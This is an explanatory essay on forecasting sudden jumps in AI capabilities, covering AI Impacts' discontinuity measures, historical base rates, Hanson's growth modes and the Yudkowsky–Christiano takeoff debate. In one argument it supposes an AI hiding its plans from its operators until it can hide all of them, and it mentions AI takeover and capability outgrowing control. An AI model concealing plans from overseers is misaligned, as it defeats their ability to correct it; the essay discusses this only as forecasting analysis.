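# How to estimate the probability of a sudden jump in AI capabilities before one has happened

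## What a discontinuous transition is and how its probability is stated

A discontinuous transition in artificial intelligence (AI) is a sudden gain in what AI systems can do, large enough to put them far ahead of their earlier trend. Most discussion of it concerns the lead-up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, and the time just after AGI arrives. Researchers disagree about how likely such a transition is. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a single project whose AI rapidly outpaces the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that progress would be very fast but continuous, because AI that speeds up research a little will come before AI that speeds it up a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*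 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists this as one of the three main disputes among AGI forecasters.

Forecasters usually estimate a probability by counting past cases, as when an insurer divides last year's house fires by the number of houses. No discontinuous transition to AGI has happened, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as the history of other technologies and measurements of present AI. Gradual progress would leave time to test slightly weaker systems and, as AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel stresses, to learn by trial and error, whereas a sudden jump would come with little warning. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* draws the same contrast. The more probable a jump is, the more safeguards developers must finish before they see the systems that need them.

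### Years of past progress gained at once

The research group AI Impacts studies past technologies to forecast AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level its past trend predicted. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the past rate that the advance delivers at once.

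AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity as the number of years the advance would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. In an invented example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, the trend had been adding 2 units a year, and a new advance reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years on the old trend, so the discontinuity is (800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. If a measure that used to double every ten years rises eightfold in a single year, it has made three doublings, or thirty years of progress, in one year, which is a discontinuity of 29 years.

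AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress and large if it represents at least a hundred. In 2007 the record for chess programs jumped by a little over five years of progress, which counts as a discontinuity but not a substantial one. The measure subtracts elapsed time, so if a field stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in one step, the discontinuity is zero.

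AI Impacts excludes measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress but is of no interest. The same problem applies to the number of AGI systems. AI Impacts reasons that if the first AGI system mattered, it would also raise some broader measure that already has a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and the discontinuity should appear there.

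Choosing the past trend takes judgement, and the choice of curve can decide the result. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* usually assumes a straight line or an exponential curve and takes the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the stretch judged relevant. It accepts a new, faster trend only after two unexpectedly large gains in a row. With Royal Navy ships of the line used to represent ships in general, the steamship Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, whose growth rate itself keeps rising. Partly because of such cases, AI Impacts reserves the word "robust" for a clear departure from an established trend.

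A threshold set in years of progress also requires a larger jump in a faster-moving field. Ten years of progress at once is a gain of about 22% on a measure that grows 2% a year, but about a thousandfold on one that doubles every year. Once forecasters accept the faster AI progress of 2026 as the trend, a jump must therefore be larger to count as a discontinuity.

### Other kinds of abruptness

People call progress sudden when it is discontinuous, but also when it accelerates or is simply fast. Take again the measure that stood at 600 and gained 2 units a year. In a discontinuity, it leaps to 800 and may then go back to gaining 2 a year. In an acceleration, the yearly gain rises permanently to, say, 6. The measure then pulls away from its old trend by 4 units a year, so it is far above that trend only after a few decades. Growth can also be fast without a leap or a change in the growth rate.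 A measure that has doubled every year since records began has no break in its trend, yet each year adds as much as all the years before it combined.

The size of a discontinuity is also separate from the calendar time it takes. The 95-year discontinuity in the example may have taken five years to build. Sarma and colleagues explain that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses calendar time to define the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He calls takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. Christiano instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth, and calls it slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A single takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's, for instance if capabilities rose rapidly inside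 a laboratory well before anyone deployed them.

Continuous progress can still be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that as long as AI capability grows faster than the means of controlling it, the gap between the two widens without any jump. How large the gap becomes depends on how much faster capability grows and for how long.

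The case people most often misclassify is AI that helps to build better AI. AI Impacts does not count this feedback loop as strictly a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, but it grants that the loop could look much like one to the people living through it. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, treats the length of the handover from human-driven to AI-driven research, the increase in pace it brings and any acceleration afterwards as separate quantities. The handover could last months or decades, and it could double the pace of progress or multiply it by a hundred. A short handover need not bring a large increase, so one lasting a few months might only double the pace.

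A forecast also needs to specify whether the discontinuity comes on the way to human-level AI or after it. Garfinkel coined the term "sudden emergence" for a history in which AI systems remain mostly inconsequential and then jump to being extremely capable. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes this as a discontinuity *to* AGI, not *from* it. In an "explosive aftermath", by contrast, progress explodes once AI has reached roughly human level. Someone who predicts a "hard takeoff" may mean either, and neither implies the other. AI could reach human level gradually and then improve very quickly, or it could jump to human level and then improve modestly. The distinction affects which evidence is relevant, because the history of technological jumps bears mostly on sudden emergence, while models of AI doing research bear mostly on the aftermath.

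### The metric, the sampling and the observer

AI Impacts lists eight measures that a better cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, might improve, including cotton ginned per minute in a laboratory, the cost of ginning, and injuries to workers. A new gin could produce a large jump in one of these measures and barely change another. Someone determined to find a discontinuity can even construct a measure that has one. AI Impacts gives the example of the rate of seltzer deliveries to one street, around the time a household there discovered a cheap shop.

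The difficulty is greater with AI because much of the record consists of test scores. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on progress, warns that a record can contain many scores without measuring any one stable quantity.

Assessments of the same model can differ widely, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill into one index and put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests concern exploiting flaws in software. Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance was in finding flaws, because reports of new flaws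 rose steeply after the release but spending on the search for them had probably risen steeply too. Some earlier comparisons had shown little difference between Mythos Preview and a rival model because the testers had used a weaker early version or tests on which both models already scored near the maximum.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges, where a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. Whether the model breaks a trend also depends on which models it is compared with. *Claude Mythos #3* relays an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam in which it breaks the trend of Anthropic's own models on a general index of capability, but not the trend across all laboratories.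 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the analysis means much. Seven months is also far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that, if such hacking skills became widely available, software makers would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

How often someone takes a reading can also change the answer. Suppose the 200 units between 600 and 800 came steadily, at 40 a year for five years. An observer with one reading at each end finds a discontinuity of 95 years. An observer with yearly readings first finds a gain of 40 units, which is 20 years of progress at the old rate in a single year, and so a discontinuity of 19 years. This observer then finds a second discontinuity of about the same size, and after that accepts a new trend. With monthly readings, no single gain amounts to even two years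 of progress at the old rate, so the observer sees only an acceleration. Sparse records can thus make an acceleration look like a discontinuity. AI Impacts' dating rule tends to have the same effect, because if the researchers know only that progress occurred between 2010 and 2015, they enter all of it in 2015.

Whether progress seems sudden also depends on the observer. In an illustration from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the growth rate is the same. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin applies this idea to Mythos. He argues that a straight line on a graph does not rule out a huge jump in practical impact, and that people may have ignored the trend until one model drew their attention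 to it.

Some critics conclude that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous is close to useless. They argue that a historian with enough archives, hindsight and variables to choose from can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution. A gradual trend that only a few specialists noticed doesn't help everyone else who was surprised by the outcome. For example, the Aztecs encountered large European ships suddenly, even though Europeans had developed them gradually. People outside AI companies may be in a similar position because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, they may see little of a gain inside a laboratory until the company decides to deploy it.

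Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has judged a broad list of technologies for discontinuities, replied that a judge need not explain away every break. Radar went through several successively better versions during the Second World War, but Sempere still classed it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast, and noted that it sharply reduced the effectiveness of German submarines. Even if hindsight did smooth over some real breaks, the remaining ones would give a minimum for how often breaks occur. Breaks can therefore still be counted, but a verdict based on speed and consequences is looser than one measured in years of past progress, and it will count some accelerations as discontinuities. The reply also doesn't resolve the problem of viewpoint, which a forecaster can deal with only by naming the metric and the observer before anyone knows which curve will look smooth.

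### Credences, base rates and odds

Once the event is specific enough, a forecaster can assign it a credence, which is a degree of belief stated as a probability. The prior is the credence held before seeing a given piece of evidence. A common way to get a first prior is to choose a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar, and use its base rate, which is how often the event occurred in those cases. AI Impacts first looks at technologies in general, then considers arguments that AGI is different. It judged the base rate of large discontinuities to be extremely low, although *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that each brought as much progress at once as more than a century at the previous rate.

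The likelihood ratio of new evidence is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 out of 20 technologies in the reference class had a discontinuity. The base rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An experiment then gives a result that is three times as probable if AI is heading for a discontinuity as it is otherwise. The odds become 3 to 9, and the credence rises from 10% to 25%. Even a striking result would leave the credence at 10% if it were equally probable either way, because the ratio would be 1.

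An acceleration in AI progress raises the probability of a discontinuity only to the extent that the acceleration is more likely if a discontinuity is coming than if progress will simply continue at the faster rate.

The terms of a forecast matter as much as its percentage. Giving 10% to a ten-year discontinuity on some measure of AI, at any time, is a cautious claim compared with the bold one of giving 10% to a hundred-year discontinuity in general capability before AGI and before 2030. The time span alone can change the figure a lot. A constant 1% chance per year comes to about 18% over twenty years, so a forecaster who says "1%" for one year may hold the same opinion as one who says "18%" for twenty.

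## How often past technologies improved in sudden jumps

The largest count of past technological jumps is the investigation that AI Impacts carried out between 2015 and 2020.

### How AI Impacts searched

AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced discontinuously. Many came from questions on Facebook and Quora, private conversations and a bounty for examples, and the researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. When they described their methods, they had yet to finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions. AI Impacts reports that the finished work covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridges and particle accelerators to deaths from syphilis.

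The researchers went through each trend in date order and measured the jump at every new record. *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020), by team member Rick Korzekwa, gives the figures for suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, or about 130 years of progress at the old rate.

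Even a large jump, of a hundred years or more, means little if the records are sparse or noisy, so a researcher also judged which of the 39 large jumps were robust, and 14 were. The data on western European book production have one point every fifty or hundred years, so it is not very surprising to find one a century ahead of the trend. AI Impacts therefore did not class the jump after the printing press as robust. It made the same decision about the argon flash, a very bright light source of 1943 that was about a thousand years ahead of its trend.

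Ten events produced those 14 jumps. Grace expects errors in the details, but would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three events.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship Great Eastern | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
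| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
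| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

### From a share of trends to a yearly rate

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contain at least one large robust jump, but these twelve are not independent. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of them, because AI Impacts measured the height of structures in several ways that coincide in antiquity, and the Great Eastern accounts for two. If the trends are grouped by area of technology, 9 of the 21 areas contain such a jump.

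A forecaster also needs the chance of a jump in a given period. The average trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, which implies a 1% chance of one over ten years and nearly 10% over a century. This average gives every trend the same weight, however long it is. When AI Impacts pools all the years of all the trends, the rate falls to about 0.0002 a year, largely because some records begin with thousands of years of poor data.

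AI Impacts also found that 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. The share should be smaller in a field such as AI, where new records are frequent and each ordinary step is therefore smaller. A jump of a hundred years' progress equals about a hundred ordinary steps in a trend with one record a year, but about a thousand in a trend with ten. Applying the 1.4% rate to ten records a year gives a 13% chance of a large jump each year, which is probably too high.

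AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The researchers had asked people for examples of discontinuities, so their collection is likely to contain many more than a random sample would. The bound isn't strict, because they examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The robustness requirement may also exclude real jumps for which only poor data survive. Sempere objects that it excludes the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press. Nobody has measured how much the search for good examples raised the 32% figure, so a forecaster has to guess how far to lower it. Grace still came to think large jumps are more common than she had supposed, partly because the team found many where it had not been looking for them.

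Jumps often coincided with lasting changes in the rate of progress. By Grace's quick count, that rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity, large or small. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely.

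These data do not support inferring from the faster AI progress of 2026 that a jump will follow. In most of the 15 trends, the jump came when the pace changed, not later. A trend can also speed up without a jump. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour a year after them, yet no single record was ten years ahead of the long-run line.

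### Which measures jump

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how close they come to the purpose of the activity. A feature is a desirable property that is not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure roughly captures that purpose, such as how much cotton one person can gin in a day. Of 16 trends in features of products, 11 (69%) had a large jump, robust or not. Of 8 trends in technical features, such as the intensity of light, 3 had one. None of the 6 trends in product performance had one.

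Past cases suggest that sudden jumps are more likely in measures that few people are trying to improve. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship would be a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and was used mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. One person can advance a neglected measure by a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, but when a whole industry is competing to raise a measure, the competitors have probably taken the easy gains already.

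The contrast between features and performance is suggestive, but it comes from few trends. Large jumps occurred in 39% of the 38 trends, and at that rate a group of six would have none about one time in twenty. The count of zero also depends on how AI Impacts treated bad data. Cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of over a thousand years each in cotton ginned per person, but AI Impacts suspects it is missing data on earlier gins and evidently left these two out.

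Jumps also occur when a technology must meet some requirement before it can enter the record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no aeroplane had the range for a non-stop crossing until 1919, so sixteen years of steady improvement in speed entered the transatlantic record at once.

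The 1957 missile is a purer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to cross therefore had to break the speed record for crossings by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. AI could show a similar jump if people count only the jobs it completes without help. Years of improvement in individual skills would not affect that count until AI gained the last skill it needed, though anyone measuring the skills separately would have some warning.

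The AI Impacts collection includes two trends from AI, and neither has a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that, in Grace's account, a lead of four years is noticeable. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012 and helped to start the present era of AI, was only a few years ahead of its trend. That trend consisted of only two years of results, so it is a weak guide to the normal rate of progress. Two trends are also weak evidence that AI is smoother than other technologies. Twenty of the other 36 trends had a jump of at least ten years, and if AI trends had such jumps at the same rate, two of them would both lack one about one time in five.

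Whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, counts as a discontinuity also depends on the measure. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about ten times as many as the largest language model released a few months earlier. That may have been a discontinuity in size, but GPT-3's error in predicting text, which is closer to a measure of performance, continued an existing trend.

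General capability is more like performance than like a feature, and many well-funded laboratories are trying to raise it. Based on these trends, a large jump in general capability is less likely than one in some narrow ability. But a jump in a narrow ability can matter too. In a discussion of Sempere's work, one participant argued that a jump in any strategically important ability would be enough to matter, whatever happened to the broader measures. If there were ten such abilities, each with an independent 5% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 40%. The real chance would be lower than in this invented example, because abilities that depend on the same models tend to improve together.

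### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

One way to avoid a biased sample is to use a list made for another purpose. In 2020 Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had probably not been thinking about discontinuities. He judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia entry, without fitting any curves. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18, including ceramics, roller coasters and the telephone, probably had none. In his table, 12 of the discontinuities are big, or 24% of the list, including those in printing, aviation, aluminium and radar. The list also includes perpetual motion machines, which can only lower the rate.

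Sempere admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. To make his result comparable with AI Impacts', he assumes that a more thorough investigation would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust. That leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%, which he rounds to about 10%.

He then estimated how long such jumps take to arrive. The average wait from the first mention of a technology to its first big jump was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year. But for example, people had thought about flying machines for many centuries before they could build one. Sempere therefore left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average wait fell to 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. Multiplying that by the 10% of technologies that do jump gives 0.1% a year.

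The AI Impacts average is also 0.1% a year, but the two estimates are not independent. Sempere's assumption that a third of the big jumps would prove large and robust is based on the 32% from AI Impacts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity at some point and, if one ever happens, perhaps a 2% chance per year of it happening. Multiplying these gives 0.6% for the first year. He says he did not derive the adjustment in a principled way but drew on his experience as a forecaster, and he mentioned GPT-3 as a possible discontinuity. He thought that more reflection might change the numbers substantially and acknowledged that they might apply only while humans do the research.

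A member of the AI Impacts team thought that 8% might be too high. The team had narrowed its cases in stages, from all technologies to those somebody suggested, then to those that looked promising after a little research, and finally to those with large robust jumps. The 32% is the share of promising cases that had large robust jumps, whereas Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that look promising. Multiplying the two is reasonable if both researchers mean the same thing by a promising case.

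The critic tested this on eight technologies that appear in both investigations. Sempere had rated seven of them as big, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three, or about 42%. This would raise the estimate slightly, to 10%. The critic's main worry was that many entries on the Wikipedia list are whole fields. Robotics contains far more technologies than condoms do, and a broad field can easily contain a jump even if jumps in any one technology are very rare. AI may well count as a field, in which case the higher figure would be about right. But that figure would also cover jumps that hardly matter for safety, such as one in diagnosing cancer, as well as more worrying ones, such as one in predicting geopolitics.

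Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to correct the discount. If the true share were 32%, there would be a 27% chance of three successes out of eight and a 28% chance of two. He also divided his list into 21 broad and 29 narrow technologies and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group. He found medium ones in 29% of the broad group and 10% of the narrow group. The critic's argument implies that broad fields should have more jumps, so the results for big jumps count against it and those for medium jumps somewhat support it. Sempere suggested that broad fields have more places for a jump to occur, but that each jump moves the whole field less.

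Another critic accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump somewhere in a field's history, but said the important question is whether AI will jump at about the point where it reaches human level. If a jump is equally likely at any time in a field's history, and the dangerous period around human level makes up a fifth of that history, then a 24% chance overall means about a 5% chance of a jump in the dangerous period.

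The same critic doubted several of Sempere's examples. Aviation and spaceflight went from nothing to something, and AI is already well past that point. Car makers had made little effort to speed up production before Henry Ford, while people have worked on AI for decades. Radar improved quickly because governments spent heavily on it during the war. A sudden rise in spending could in principle produce a jump in AI too, but the rise would have to be very large. According to a 2020 calculation, a secret American programme costing a trillion dollars would have spent 10,000 times as much as the leading projects of the time. That increase was equivalent to slightly less than four years of progress at the rate the largest training runs were then growing.

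### The growth modes of the world economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, counts changes in the growth rate of the world economy instead. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes economic history as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. Hanson used 54 estimates of total world output over the past two million years. For most of that time nobody recorded output, so the estimates rely on population size and on the assumption that people lived near subsistence.

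Hanson joined each mode to the next by combining their outputs *x* and *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the faster mode take over more abruptly, and a value near 0 makes the transition very slow. Three modes fit the data with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Time for world output to double | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
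| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

In each mode, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. The best fit for the move to farming was an *a* of 2.4, a sharp transition, which Hanson attributes to competition between farmers and hunters for land and labour. The best fit for the move to industry was 0.094, a very gradual transition, because industry and farming helped each other. This change is so slow in the model that the economy was still in the middle of it when Hanson wrote, with output doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3.

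Hanson then calculated that if the next transition shortened the doubling time by the same factors as the earlier ones, the new doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The estimate varies a good deal with the method. In a June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years. A sum of four exponential curves, which fits the data almost as well as the three modes, gives a range of about two and a half weeks to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes only that the history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

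Hanson also tested the method on data up to 1900. The sum of curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the move to industry forty years later. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

A new growth mode accelerates world output without creating a discontinuity, even at the sharpest possible setting of *a*. But with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, output would double more than 22 times in a year, which is about 340 years of growth at one doubling every 15 years. An economist with only annual figures would record a very large discontinuity.

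Two transitions are too few to give a precise rate. If such events occur independently, a count of two is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. The estimate depends just as much on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of world output. Two transitions in the past ten thousand years imply a chance of about 2% per century. Hanson's method uses doublings, and his first two growth modes lasted about eight doublings each. If every doubling carries a one-in-eight chance of a transition, and doublings now take 15 years, the chance over a century is nearly 60%.

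In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz raised this difficulty with a similar model by the forecaster Ege Erdil, asking how anyone could infer a coherent series of "phase shifts" from just two transitions in human history. Erdil answered that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last either, and that any forecast needs some model of how often such changes happen. That is a fair reason to have a model, but it does not make an estimate from two events any more precise.

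It is also uncertain whether there were separate modes at all. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an analysis in which the economy has on average doubled faster the bigger it has become. If so, history contains one long acceleration, with no transitions to count. Hanson had tried a simple curve of this kind, but it fitted worse, with an average error of 10%, and made output infinite in 2004. The early data are too poor to settle the question. In the later blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls them "pretty poor" and expects the move from foraging to farming to have been about as smooth as the move to industry, though it was much sharper in his earlier fit.

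### Which reference class AI belongs to

These rates apply to AI only if AI belongs in the same class as the cases they were drawn from. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls arguments over which class to use "reference class tennis". One commenter had classed the belief in a coming intelligence explosion with beliefs in a new world, good or evil, and claimed that such beliefs had come true 0% of the time. Hanson had classed the explosion itself with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, all of which happened. Both were taking the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one.

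Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, told Hanson that no past situation is similar enough to AI for this method to work. He thought it needs cases that are close to independent draws from a single distribution, as house fires roughly are for an insurer. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people tend to choose their analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing did not include this condition. Yudkowsky's standard would also rule out the AI Impacts trends, since ships, pyramids and superconductors are hardly draws from one distribution. Without a base rate, a forecaster would have to rely on arguments about how AI works.

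AI Impacts takes a middle position and uses technologies in general as its starting point. It found the arguments that AGI is more prone to jumps than other technologies unconvincing, but did not rule them out.

Some of the disagreement is about which past cases resemble AI. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the AI researcher Nate Soares and Yudkowsky say the main dispute is whether early AGI will improve because existing systems continue along their present curves or because new systems arrive on much steeper ones. The second possibility resembles the rockets that overtook aeroplanes in 1957. Those who expect continuity answer that in large and important fields people usually notice the steeper curve and invest in it well before it crosses the old one, as they did with solar power and digital computers. They consider rockets a poor guide to AI because few people were trying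 to cross the Atlantic with them until shortly before it became possible.

AI Impacts' average rate implies a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in a given measure over ten years. Sempere's adjusted figures for AI imply 5% to 6% over the same period. Hanson's growth modes, counted in doublings, imply 8% or 9%, but for a lasting acceleration of the whole economy. The reference class of failed beliefs in a coming new world implies zero. These estimates differ partly because they are for different events, so their average would not be the probability of any particular event.

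## What human evolution, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo are taken to show

Much of the debate about AI takeoff concerns a few individual cases. Forecasters can count past jumps to estimate how often they happen, but they can also study a single case for a cause that might operate in AI too. In February 2018 Grace and Christiano each published a collection of such arguments for expecting a jump. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace found none of them very compelling, but suspected that some were missing, because many people who had thought about the subject did expect a jump. Yudkowsky answered Christiano at length in September 2021, and in the written debate that followed they kept returning to human evolution, the atomic bomb, and AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go.

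### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano observes that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make. If many people want the thing, and the worse version is almost as good, someone will make the worse version first. He argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on an AI that would transform the world but couldn't take it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. Investors would pursue those profits, so he expects the less powerful AI to come first.

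Yudkowsky rejects, as general rules, two assumptions behind this reasoning. The first is that a slightly worse technology is only slightly less useful, and the second is that people fund the lesser version as soon as it would be profitable. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but the prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI that could hide only 95% of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting. As for funding, he expects regulation to keep many half-capable systems out of the economy, so that they earn little and give little warning.

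These examples show that a useful partial version doesn't always exist, but not whether AI has one. Astral Codex Ten objects that Yudkowsky has to assume a long period when better technology brings almost no return, followed by superintelligence, and that such a specific prediction needs its own evidence. Yudkowsky's best candidate for that evidence is the human brain.

### A small change in brains

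About seven million years of evolution separate humans from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when many groups of animals first appeared. Astral Codex Ten calculates that, on the same scale, AI would take about a year to go from chimp level to human level, but acknowledges that the comparison is forced. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between chimps and humans, but it had also roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimps, with far less dramatic results.

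Yudkowsky infers that there is a missing ingredient, some fairly small change to a chimp-like brain that opens up a great many skills at once. Natural selection can add only so many genes in a few million years, yet humans became able to master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, and their ancestors had not been selected for any of these skills. If AI researchers came across an equivalent change, their systems might go from narrow skills to general ability in one step.

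The AI Impacts review also covers the argument that intelligence may come down to one simple algorithm. Inventors find a simple thing in a few steps, so if it is also very valuable, each step must bring a large gain. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities have been rare. To support the argument, someone would have to show that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Evolution's having found intelligence is also only weak evidence that it is easy to find, because creatures who can ask how easy it was to find exist only where evolution succeeded.

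Christiano explains the rapid improvement in human abilities without assuming a missing ingredient. Evolution was not selecting chimps for technology, science or the ability to accumulate knowledge, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could go unused for a very long time. Once such abilities began to help individuals survive and reproduce, evolution improved them quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to have a sales department. Its sales leap when it opens one, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expects them to make any simple change that would help.

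The explanation fits what AI Impacts found in past technologies, where large jumps were common in product features but absent from product performance. AI Impacts adds that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that it is unclear whether humans were exceptionally far ahead of earlier hominids by that measure.

Culture complicates the evidence from human evolution, because individual humans may not be vastly more intelligent than apes. The difference may come from what groups can do once they have language. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, cites work by Lewis and Laland on how the value of culture depends on accurate copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, it takes 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average for someone to get it wrong. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Small gains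 in copying accuracy can therefore bring very large gains in accumulated knowledge.

Ngo gives rough credences for the main reason other animals never developed advanced culture. Culture may have been of little use to animals without better general and social skills (40%), useful but not something evolution selected for directly (45%), or too complex for them to acquire (15%). Only the second explanation fits Christiano's account well. Under the other two, a species gains culture quickly once it has the necessary skills, and an AI might gain some important ability in the same way.

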